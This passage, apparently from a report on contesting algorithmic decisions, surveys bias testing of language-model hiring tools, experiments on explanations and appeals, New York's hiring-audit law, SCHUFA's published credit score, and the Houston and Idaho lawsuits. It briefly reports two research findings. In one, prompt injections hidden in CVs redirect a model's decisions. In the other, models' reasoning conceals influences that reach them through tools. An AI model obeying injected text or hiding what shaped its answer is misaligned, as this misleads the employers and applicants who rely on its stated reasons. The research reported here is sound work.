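A single applicant needs fewer trials to learn about her own case. If the same file always gets the same answer, and changing only her name changes the decision, then her name made the difference. If the answers vary at random, she has to submit each version many times. Such a test could give Kenji, the applicant in Huang and Grote's example, the counterfactual that the employer might never provide.

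To use the method of Arcuschin and colleagues, an outsider needs only to submit applications and read the responses, but must do this on the employer's own system. Testing the same model through its public interface may give a different result, because Karvonen and Marks showed that a company description or a strict quota can create a bias that is absent without it. Organisations can also run these tests themselves and keep the results private. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a testing program whose code and report remain inside the organisation that uses it. Outsiders may ask to inspect them, subject to the organisation's review.

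### Examining the model's internal activity

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction u associated with race. They then changed each activation v to

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − m)·u

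where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction and m is the midpoint between the two groups. If White applicants average 3 on this scale and Black applicants average −1, everyone is moved to 1. The researchers did the same for gender.

In four open models, this reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned a historically Black college. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. This is evidence that something closely associated with race influenced the decisions, even though the written reasoning never mentioned it. An auditor could test one rejected applicant's file the same way, by running it with and without the change. But this requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it. For most commercial models, only the developer could run the test or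 give an auditor access to the weights.

### Language models inside larger systems

In most of these experiments, the model received everything in a single message. An employer's software may instead fetch a CV from a database and add the recruiter's notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether it matters how information reaches the model. They put the same information about a user's preferences, such as political views, in the same words, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. When the answer followed the preference, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the decision to follow it.

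All 15 models mentioned the user's preference less often when it came from the tool than when it came in a simple message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also mentioned it less when they had to infer it from raw material such as emails. Telling the models to state the source of all relevant information and how it had shaped the answer reduced the difference in hidden influence between the two routes for seven models but increased it for four. These cues concerned what users wanted to hear, so the rates may differ for facts about job applicants. But a model tested with simple messages may disclose less when it works inside hiring software.

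The software around a model can also change its decisions. Roy and colleagues hid instructions to the model in CVs, which succeeded in up to about 96 percent of cases. When the software clearly separated the CV from the employer's instructions, the rate fell below 6 percent. After a successful attack, the decision, the assessment of qualifications and the stated reasons could contradict each other. An auditor therefore needs a record of everything the model received, including the recruiter's requests and any hidden text.

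## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Even an accurate explanation helps someone contest a decision only if they notice what is wrong and act on it. Researchers test this by showing people decisions with different explanations, or with none, and comparing their reactions. Most of these experiments measure how fair people think a decision is, and only a few measure whether people can tell a wrong decision from a right one.

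### Noticing an unfair decision

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues wrote short stories in which a computer, for example, refused someone a loan, passed them over for promotion or denied them the cheapest car insurance. They explained the decisions in four ways: listing how strongly each input counted, stating which changes would have reversed the decision, describing a similar past customer, or giving statistics about people of the same age, sex or income.

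In an online experiment, 325 British participants each saw either one style of explanation or none, then rated on a five-point scale whether the process was fair and the outcome deserved. The style made little difference to their ratings. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, as if four companies had each turned her down. They rated comparisons with a past customer as less fair than statements of what would have changed the outcome. In one comparison, a driver called Sarah learned that she did not qualify for the cheapest insurance because a similar driver, Claire, had had an accident the following year. Applicants usually get a single explanation, so the first experiment is closer to their situation. But neither experiment included demonstrably wrong decisions, so the ratings cannot show whether explanations help people find errors.

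In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) used a model with a known fault, trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. For 23 of about 1,000 defendants, changing the person's race reversed the prediction. They asked 160 American online workers to rate the fairness of the predictions for six defendants each, two of them from this group. Participants rated the predictions for these two as less fair, and the difference was larger when the explanation concerned the individual case than when it described how the model worked in general. For example, one explanation of an individual case was that a man called Nolan would have had a better prediction if he had been white.

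So people can notice direct discrimination when an explanation states it explicitly. However, about a third of the participants thought using race was acceptable or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair than a corrected version. The experiment also made discrimination unusually easy to notice, because the program tested every input and reported race whenever changing it reversed the prediction. A company could choose to report a different change.

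Models can also discriminate indirectly, through an input that is related to sex or race. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of discrimination in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 Americans to act as lenders and judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, after seeing each application and a model's prediction. The predictions were favourable for three out of five men but only two out of five women. Some participants saw the applicants' gender, while others saw their university instead, and the model rated applicants from women's colleges lower. Some participants in each group also saw a chart of how much each input had affected the prediction.

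Participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed a women's college. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who didn't. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart may have helped participants to rationalise the model's predictions. The chart also made participants' judgements more accurate, but the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid late more often, which makes the improvement less reassuring.

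After ten applications, the researchers told participants that the model approved women at about two thirds of the rate for men, and that a rate below 80 percent of the men's rate counts as a sign of discrimination. Some participants also learned which universities were attended mostly by women. Among those who had seen universities, people with the chart now recognised the bias more often and approved more women. People without the chart recognised it more often if they had learned both facts, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. A letter about a single refusal normally contains neither the approval rates for men and women nor information about which universities are attended mostly by women.

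Recognising that a model is biased is also different from recognising which of its outputs are wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to identify occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI system. The explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the system's recommendation. According to Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants overrode the recommendation 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words concerned gender than when they seemed relevant to the job, but these overrides were no more accurate. Participants had reason to suspect the system but could not tell from this which recommendations were wrong, as one would expect from the proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues.

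### When the explanation hides the problem

An explanation that looks sensible can make people less careful. Schoeffer and colleagues found that when the explanation highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, participants relied on the system in a way that reinforced errors matching gender stereotypes.

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed earlier experiments and found that explanations could raise or lower perceived fairness. In one of them, fairness ratings fell when explanations helped people see that an algorithm had divided something unevenly, and rose when they helped people see that it had divided it equally. Explanations should affect ratings this way if they are true.

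People in an experiment usually cannot check whether an explanation is true. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants considered a hiring decision more unfair when the explanation openly cited gender than when it cited the applicant's experience or when they received no explanation. But the researchers note that employers would not give such an explanation, because admitting discrimination would expose them to prosecution. An employer who rejected a woman because of her gender would be more likely to cite her experience, and participants would have no reason to rate that decision differently from one that was really based on experience.

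The British experiments also show that people's ratings depend little on whether an explanation is true. Binns and colleagues invented their explanations, and no real model had produced the decisions. Participants who said they understood how a decision had been made still tended to consider the process fairer, with a correlation of 0.40. A company that wanted its decisions to look fair could therefore run a similar experiment and choose the explanation with the best ratings without checking whether it was faithful.

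### Trust and the intention to appeal

If explanations make decisions seem fairer, they may also make people less inclined to challenge them. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (10 November 2026) describes a test of this by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

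On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the general explanation and 4.33 with the one about their own case. All three figures are above the middle of the scale, so even participants who received explanations leaned towards appealing.

Participants became less willing to appeal mostly because of a general account of how the AI works. Such an account cannot show whether a particular ruling is right, so the main reason cannot be that they had checked the ruling and found it correct. The researchers' analysis suggests that feeling respected was another reason, since it accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the connection between explanations and trust. A misleading explanation could presumably make people feel just as respected.

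People react similarly to fair treatment when no AI is involved. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that participants who had experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against a ruling than those who had experienced an unfair one. The effect on trust was not significant among people who largely attributed the outcome of their case to external causes.

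The number of appeals does not show whether an explanation has helped, although courts and companies may welcome fewer appeals because hopeless ones waste everyone's time and money. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 60 percent of the 1,000 would appeal without an explanation. The table compares two explanations that each reduce the number of appeals to 450.

| | Appeals by the 900 rightly refused | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | Total |
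|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone equally | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Explanation that helps people tell whether the bank was right | 360 | 90 | 450 |

The bank would see the same fall in appeals in both cases. But with the reassuring explanation, 55 wrongly refused people would not appeal, compared with 10 if the explanation helped them judge their own case. A better measure is

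Pr(appeal | wrong decision) − Pr(appeal | correct decision)

This value is zero in the first two rows and 0.5 in the third. The press release gives one average for each group without separating correct from mistaken rulings, so readers cannot tell from it which kind of explanation participants received.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues that contesting a decision has value in itself, apart from correcting errors, because it respects people's dignity. On this view, fewer appeals are a good sign if people feel that the court has already listened to them, but not if they have only received a polite explanation of how the software works.

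Appeals also reveal only errors that hurt the person affected. Someone who gets a loan because of a mistake is unlikely to complain, however good the explanation is. Pfeuffer reports an experiment with 929 people in which a favourable outcome predicted perceived fairness and trust more strongly than any other factor, including the system's transparency. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found that a favourable outcome had a larger effect than telling people that the algorithm's error rates were very biased.

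### Explanation, human review or a right to appeal

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with two other safeguards that the law can provide, human oversight and a right to contest, using a loan scenario and 267 participants. Explanations improved people's view of the information they had received, and the right to contest improved their view of the procedure. Both contributed to how fair the decision seemed overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference, although a study of this size could have missed a modest effect.

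In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review and a quick result. This does not necessarily contradict the loan study, because an applicant may care a great deal about who hears her objection even if she cares little whether an employee supervises the bank's model.

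These studies measure what people want, which may not be what would correct the most errors. A friendly reviewer who always upholds the model's decision might score well in both studies. People's preferences still matter, because they may not use a procedure they distrust or find humiliating, and few errors would then be found. In interviews by Binns and colleagues, one participant complained that automated decisions left no room for negotiation.

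In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) criticises most earlier research for treating explanations as an end in themselves instead of studying them together with the right to contest. Yurrita wants explanations to cover both what produced a particular result and why an organisation developed and introduced the system, which is close to the justifications that Vredenburgh and Górski call for. None of the experiments described here tested whether people given such a justification are better at challenging a wrong decision than people given technical details.

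### What legal experts made of standard explanations

Ordinary participants might do badly because they lack legal knowledge. *The explanation dialogues* tested the explanations on people with that knowledge. The researchers contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers also conducted six interviews. The experts had to imagine that they were legal consultants to a bank whose model had refused customers' loan applications.

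Every expert saw a SHAP chart showing which inputs mattered most across all customers. Each also saw two of three types of explanation for the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, or a pair of if-then rules, one for the actual decision and one for the opposite decision. They assessed each type twice, once for a customer the model had correctly rated as high-risk and once for a customer it had rated wrongly.

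The experts' clearest complaint was that the general chart contained nothing about the customer's own case. One expert suspected it was also misleading, because moving money from a savings account to a current account would not really improve a customer's chances. The experts preferred explanations of the individual decision but disagreed about which was best. Some found the if-then rules clearer than the alternatives, while others thought they were hardly any help. Several wanted plain text instead of charts.

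The counterfactuals did best as a basis for contesting the decision, but only a small majority of the six experts who saw them considered them suitable. One said customers could use them to check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought they would please customers by showing them how to improve their chances, but could not see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Counterfactuals therefore call for caution, because a customer who is pleased to have a plan may not ask whether the refusal was right. In the British interviews, one participant approved of a bank's refusal to lend to a man because the explanation told the man how much more income he would have needed.

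One expert explained that the answers were the same for both customers because a lawyer would need to know how the model worked in either case. This is reasonable for a lawyer checking whether a system complies with the GDPR. But a wrongly refused customer needs information that distinguishes her case from a correct refusal, and the explanations apparently did not provide it.

Nine participants are too few to represent the legal profession, and only four of them saw the if-then rules. The participants also answered as the bank's advisers, not the customer's. In the questionnaire, none of them thought the explanations would cause a conflict of interest between the bank and the customer, although some interviewees did see one. Lawyers acting for customers might have been more suspicious, especially because the researchers had assumed the bank's explanations were truthful.

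### What the participants could not discover

In nearly all these studies, people judged imaginary decisions or decisions about strangers. Most took part online for a small payment, and nobody lost a loan or a court case. Participants could say they would appeal without spending the time and sometimes money that a real appeal takes, so measuring how many people actually challenge decisions requires records of real disputes.

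The experiments may also underestimate explanations, because they show little about wrong data, the kind of error that explanations are best suited to exposing. A real applicant would immediately notice if an explanation cited a default she never had. The participants who read about Sarah's insurance knew only what was on the screen, so they could not have told whether her accident record belonged to someone else.

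Researchers could test this directly by asking people to fill in a questionnaire about themselves, letting a model decide who receives a real bonus, and secretly corrupting some of the answers before the model sees them. Some of those who were refused would receive an explanation and others would not, and all of them could appeal at a small cost. With about 150 wrongly refused people in each group, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 75 percent in the share who appealed. They would need roughly as many rightly refused people to find out whether explanations also discouraged hopeless appeals. The total would be about 600 refused participants, fewer than the 859 people in the Dublin study.

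## Field studies of what organisations disclose

To learn what organisations tell people in practice, researchers have had customers question their own insurers and have searched employers' websites for documents they must publish by law. Most of what they found was too general to reveal an error in anyone's case. In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA went much further and published the whole calculation behind a new score.

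### What insurers told their customers

For *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe and colleagues recruited customers of 26 home insurers in five European countries, mostly from among their own acquaintances. Each customer cited Article 15 of the GDPR and asked how the insurer had set the premium. The insurers did not know the requests were part of a study. The seven Swedish requests came from an earlier study, *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (Dexe, Ledendal and Franke, 2020), and went to companies that together held 90 to 95 percent of the Swedish market.

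| Country | Insurers asked | Replied | Named at least one type of data | Explained how at least one type affected the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Finland | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Poland | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sweden | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 24 | 21 | 4 |

Replies took between two hours and two and a half months. Insurers mentioned the customer's address most often, and many also mentioned age, living area or past claims. None seemed to give a complete list of what affected the price.

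A customer can find a mistake in her data only if she sees the values the insurer used. Dexe and colleagues describe only two replies, or one in twelve, that gave these values, both from Denmark. In one, the insurer stated that the household had two people and the house had a hard roof, which the customer could check at once. Both insurers also disclosed the exact price reductions they had applied. A customer who learned only that the type of roof mattered would also have had to request a copy of her file and compare it with the explanation.

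The researchers also looked for the four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues had tested on British participants. They found lists of inputs, usually without any indication of how much each one counted. No insurer explicitly offered a counterfactual explanation.

Poor answers were not necessarily illegal. Dexe and colleagues were confident of a violation in only three cases, two in which the insurer never replied and one in which it took too long. Several insurers denied making automated decisions. One in Finland argued that a price is an offer, not a decision, and another maintained that an employee took part in the calculation and made the final decision. If they were right, the GDPR arguably did not entitle the customers to an explanation. The customers sent their requests between December 2018 and May 2021, before the CJEU had confirmed the right to an explanation, so insurers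 might answer differently now.

The researchers saw only the letters, so they could not check whether an employee really made the final decision. They sent each insurer only one request, because several identical ones would have attracted attention. They therefore could not tell whether another customer would have received a better answer. Nobody in the study used a reply to dispute a premium, so it is unknown whether even the two detailed Danish replies would have helped anyone get a wrong price corrected.

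Many insurers cited business secrets, but they were not always the least open, since some withheld only the formula and answered the rest of the question. Other industries may be no more open than insurance. Dexe and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Sørum and Presthus sent similar requests to 15 companies, and none of them explained an algorithm.

American credit refusal notices are harder to study this way. Researchers who collected them could see whether the reasons were specific, but would need the lender's model to check whether they were true. Blattner and Spiess could check whether reasons were true because they had trained the models themselves, but no real applicant received those reasons.

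### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires employers to disclose how a tool treats groups of people instead of why it rejected one person. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers that use one must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants that they use it. The main result is the impact ratio:

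impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next stage, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about less skilled jobs.

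These figures do not show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff. Two employers can therefore use the same tool while only one has to publish an audit, and an outsider cannot tell which one. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may believe that the law does not cover it, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that responded said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, so the law had apparently affected its hiring even though it had published nothing.

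Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level, and several had clients who had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. These clients had a financial reason not to publish. The researchers calculated that fines for ignoring the law come to at most $547,500 a year, while a low ratio on a company's own website could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case.

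For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so the overall share of low ratios could still be small. Employers sometimes replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the old report could no longer compare the two.

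Even a good ratio may mean little, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

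s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

For example, an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45/150, or 0.3, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. In the published audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the least favourable assumption. That assumption is extreme, because the applicants with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group. When the researchers instead divided these applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent.

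The law allows auditors to use test data if there is too little data on real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor generated the scores with a random number function, so those scores do not show how the tool treats people. Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues thought that reports published by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies probably contained some of the same results. An applicant who reads a report based on combined data usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the company that rejected her.

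Even an accurate audit would not show a rejected applicant whether her own rejection was wrong. It could support a claim that the tool disadvantages people like her, but Wright and colleagues found no audit report with enough explanation for an ordinary applicant to use.

### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

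The agency could hardly have found the most serious violations this way. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that it took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had listed employers with published audits. An employer that had hidden its audit was not on the list. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

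Otherwise the agency relied mostly on complaints. When the comptroller's staff tested this process by calling the city's hotline, 75 percent of their calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the hotline worked, few people would have reason to call, because applicants who receive no notice usually do not know that a tool assessed them.

The agency agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools, which would give it information that no website contains. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though outsiders cannot produce such evidence by searching websites, because under this law a missing audit does not by itself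 prove a violation.

### A score that people can recalculate

SCHUFA's new score is one of the few cases in which a large company has published its calculation. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the bureau introduced the score on 17 March 2026 and reduced about 250 data points to twelve criteria. According to SCHUFA, each criterion earns points, which add up to a score between 100 and 999. This is the kind of inherently interpretable model Rudin recommends. People can see their data and score in a free online account.

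The most important criterion is payment defaults. Someone with none receives 264 points. Someone who has just settled a default receives 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two, according to Huertas. Credit checks by companies other than banks also count. People with at most one such check in the past twelve months receive 99 points, and those with two receive 71. A verified identity is worth 38 points. The other criteria include the age of a person's oldest bank account and the time spent at the current address, according to Expatica.

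Suppose the refused applicant lives in Germany, and the default on her file belongs to someone with the same name who has just paid the debt. Two online shops have also checked her credit in the past year. Assume the remaining nine criteria give her 400 points in total.

| Criterion | Points on her current file | Points without the false default |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 | 264 |
| Credit checks by companies other than banks | 71 | 71 |
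| Verified identity | 38 | 38 |
| Nine other criteria (assumed) | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 609 | 773 |

She can see that the false default lowers her score by 164 points. She can also check whether SCHUFA followed its own rules. SCHUFA counts several credit checks within 28 days as one, so if the two shops made theirs in the same week, she should have 99 points for that criterion and a corrected total of 801. She can do all this without an expert or a court. If the other person had not yet paid the debt, the table would not help her, because SCHUFA does not calculate a score for anyone with an unsettled default. She would still see the default in her account.

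A published scoring table comes close to what the court-appointed expert demanded in the Austrian case of CK. The expert also wanted other people's scores, but the table makes those less necessary because each person can check her own score against the same rules. The table also avoids a problem with SHAP values, which change with the comparison group. In the table, the default makes a difference of 164 points for anybody with the same record, whoever else is in the data.

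But the company that refuses her may not have used this score. In the months after the launch, SCHUFA reported that about 25 percent of the companies that had used its older industry scores had adopted the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about half of all companies, and 25 of the largest 100, to use it by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so companies have until the end of 2028. Until then, an applicant may recalculate her new score correctly while the lender uses an older one that she cannot reproduce, so she should first ask the lender which score it used.

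Because the change is gradual, researchers could compare people refused by companies that have switched with people refused by companies that have not, and find out which group more often has an error corrected and then gets the contract. Neither the insurance study nor the New York studies could measure this.

### What people complained about after publication

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), examines complaints about SCHUFA's new credit score that local advice centres received from March to May 2026. It describes selected, especially striking cases, so it cannot show how common the problems are, but it does show what people still found difficult when they could see the calculation.

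The published score is meant to let people find and contest errors, and it helped one man notice that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of time at his address. When he asked for a correction, SCHUFA would make it only if he provided an official certificate of residence, which he still had to pay for. SCHUFA did not tell him where the wrong information had come from.

Many of the other complaints were about the criteria themselves. People objected that they lost points for moving house, for changing to a cheaper bank account, or for never having needed a credit card. A 22-year-old argued that the score treated ordinary features of being young as risks. Such objections are much easier to make when the criteria are public, because someone who knew only that SCHUFA used hundreds of data points could not have complained that a particular one was unfair.

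People who knew the criteria still had no way to change them. When a customer asked SCHUFA to review his score, it told him only that the score was correct and could not be altered. The score may well have been calculated correctly. SCHUFA says it counts new bank accounts and credit cards because people who apply for many of them default more often. This may be true, but it does not establish how many points the criterion should be worth. An outside auditor can use the published table to calculate how many points a typical 22-year-old loses, but would need records of who later paid their debts to check whether the points are justified.

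Others could not understand why their rating had fallen when nothing in their lives had changed. Much of the explanation is that SCHUFA had replaced the model. Huertas cites the company's estimate that 83 percent of people stay in the same score class, 9 percent move up and 8 percent move down. If these percentages apply to all 68 million people on file, more than five million moved down. SCHUFA says the new score predicts very well, and it still supplies the old scores to most of its business customers. This resembles predictive multiplicity, because two models that SCHUFA considers good enough to sell rate about one person in six differently. It is not a strict example, because the company has not shown that the models are equally accurate, and a change of class does not always change a lender's decision. But a person who moved down could reasonably ask a lender not to rely on the score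 alone.

Another man complained about his score of 695 because he had more than €300,000 available and no debts. None of the twelve criteria measures savings. Before the change, he might have suspected a mistake in his file and spent months looking for it. Now he can see that SCHUFA left his savings out on purpose and that he will have to show them to the lender himself.

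## Records of people who tried to contest decisions

The SCHUFA customers took their complaints to advice centres, which had no power to make the company justify its criteria. Courts and regulators can demand data, formulas and testimony, and their records show which of these helped. The best-documented disputes were over teaching jobs, disability support, driving work and an energy subsidy.

### Houston's teacher scores

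From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores with a secret program called EVAAS. The program compared the average improvement of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The district's ratings used this score divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

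index = EVAAS score / standard error

A teacher with an index below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. If her pupils improved by 3.00 points less than the average and the standard error was 1.5, her index was −2.00 and she got the second-lowest rating. A shortfall of 3.02 points would have given her the lowest rating.

The school district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it considered ineffective and made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, according to magistrate judge Stephen Smith's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017). Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

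The district had given teachers a general description of the method, instructions for reading their reports, and a list of the pupils who counted towards their score, but not the equations, the program or the test results of all the pupils in the comparison. It admitted that no teacher could reproduce her own score from this information. The district could not check the scores either, because SAS kept the program secret from it. During the lawsuit, an expert for the teachers saw much more of the code than any teacher could, and still failed to reproduce the scores.

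The toy bank's applicant can recalculate her score from the formula and her own file, but a Houston teacher, as Smith concluded, could verify hers only with the data behind every teacher's score. The district explained that correcting one teacher's information would require it to pay for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change all the other teachers' results.

This mattered because of due process, the constitutional rule that the state may not take away someone's property, including a secure job, without a fair procedure. Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them tested again. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could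 question its director. Smith thought the teachers were in the same position. He wrote that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that the district could not then use the secret scores to dismiss people.

The district also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. A similar argument had succeeded in the Loomis sentencing case, but Smith did not believe a hearing officer could freely ignore the number the district itself used to define an ineffective teacher.

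The teachers won only their argument about checking the scores. Smith rejected their claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teachers, partly because one of their own experts accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. He also rejected their claims that the system was too vague and treated teachers unequally. His ruling therefore concerned whether the program had calculated the scores correctly, and left open whether they measured good teaching.

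Smith's opinion allowed the case to go to trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel of staff and managers to discuss teacher appraisal, and pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to a press release by the national teachers' union AFT. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) quotes the union side as saying that the settlement had in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had already dropped SAS in 2016. The teachers changed the policy by proving that nobody outside SAS could find out whether a score was wrong, without showing that any score was.

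### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho's formula for funding home care under Medicaid was simple enough for anyone to follow once the state released it. Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor visits the person and fills in a form about needs such as feeding, mobility and nursing. Software then starts from a fixed amount and adds or subtracts a sum for each answer. For one woman, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

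The formula is a points table in dollars. In July 2011 Idaho changed the starting amount, the inputs and their weights, and many people's budgets fell. According to Midpage's case summary, the notices gave the new amount but no reason. A lawyer for the participants told Courthouse News that the state refused to show anyone the formula until they sued. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants, writes in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that officials described the reasons for the cuts as trade secrets.

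The participants first won because they had not been given an explanation. A federal judge, B. Lynn Winmill, found that people who did not know why their budget had fallen could not prepare a response, so he blocked the cuts and restored the earlier budgets. The case grew to cover all of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme, and an appeals court upheld the wider order in 2015, as Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports. The participants kept their support without having to prove that anyone's new budget was too low.

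Winmill then rejected three drafts of a better notice. The third was nearly acceptable, but it let the assessor tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" a change. If she had relied on someone else's remarks to conclude that a man could now dress himself, he might not learn that from the notice, and he would not know whose account to dispute.

The lawsuit also gave the participants' lawyers access to the formula's history, which Winmill describes in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). Officials started with 3,512 records of past participants and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had an identity number that matched nobody, lacked data on past payments, or contained impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original,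 and one region was substantially underrepresented among them.

The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound formula. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested unknown ones too. Officials knew they should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so, and a manager testified that lawyers had advised the state to stop testing it during the lawsuit. The state's staff estimated that the formula gave an inadequate budget to between 10 and 15 percent of participants, or 360 to 540 people. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but Winmill noted that this did not help people whose budgets were too small.

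An explanation of K.C.'s budget would have included none of this. She could have received a notice that listed every addition and subtraction correctly, and checked the sum, without learning that the amounts came from a small and damaged set of records.

Idaho had once let staff reconsider budgets, and 62 percent of the reviewed budgets rose. People presumably asked for a review when they had reason to think their budget was too low, so the figure can't be applied to all budgets. This would also explain why it is so much higher than the state's estimate of 10 to 15 percent. Still, the increases suggest that a person reading the file could find errors that the formula had missed.

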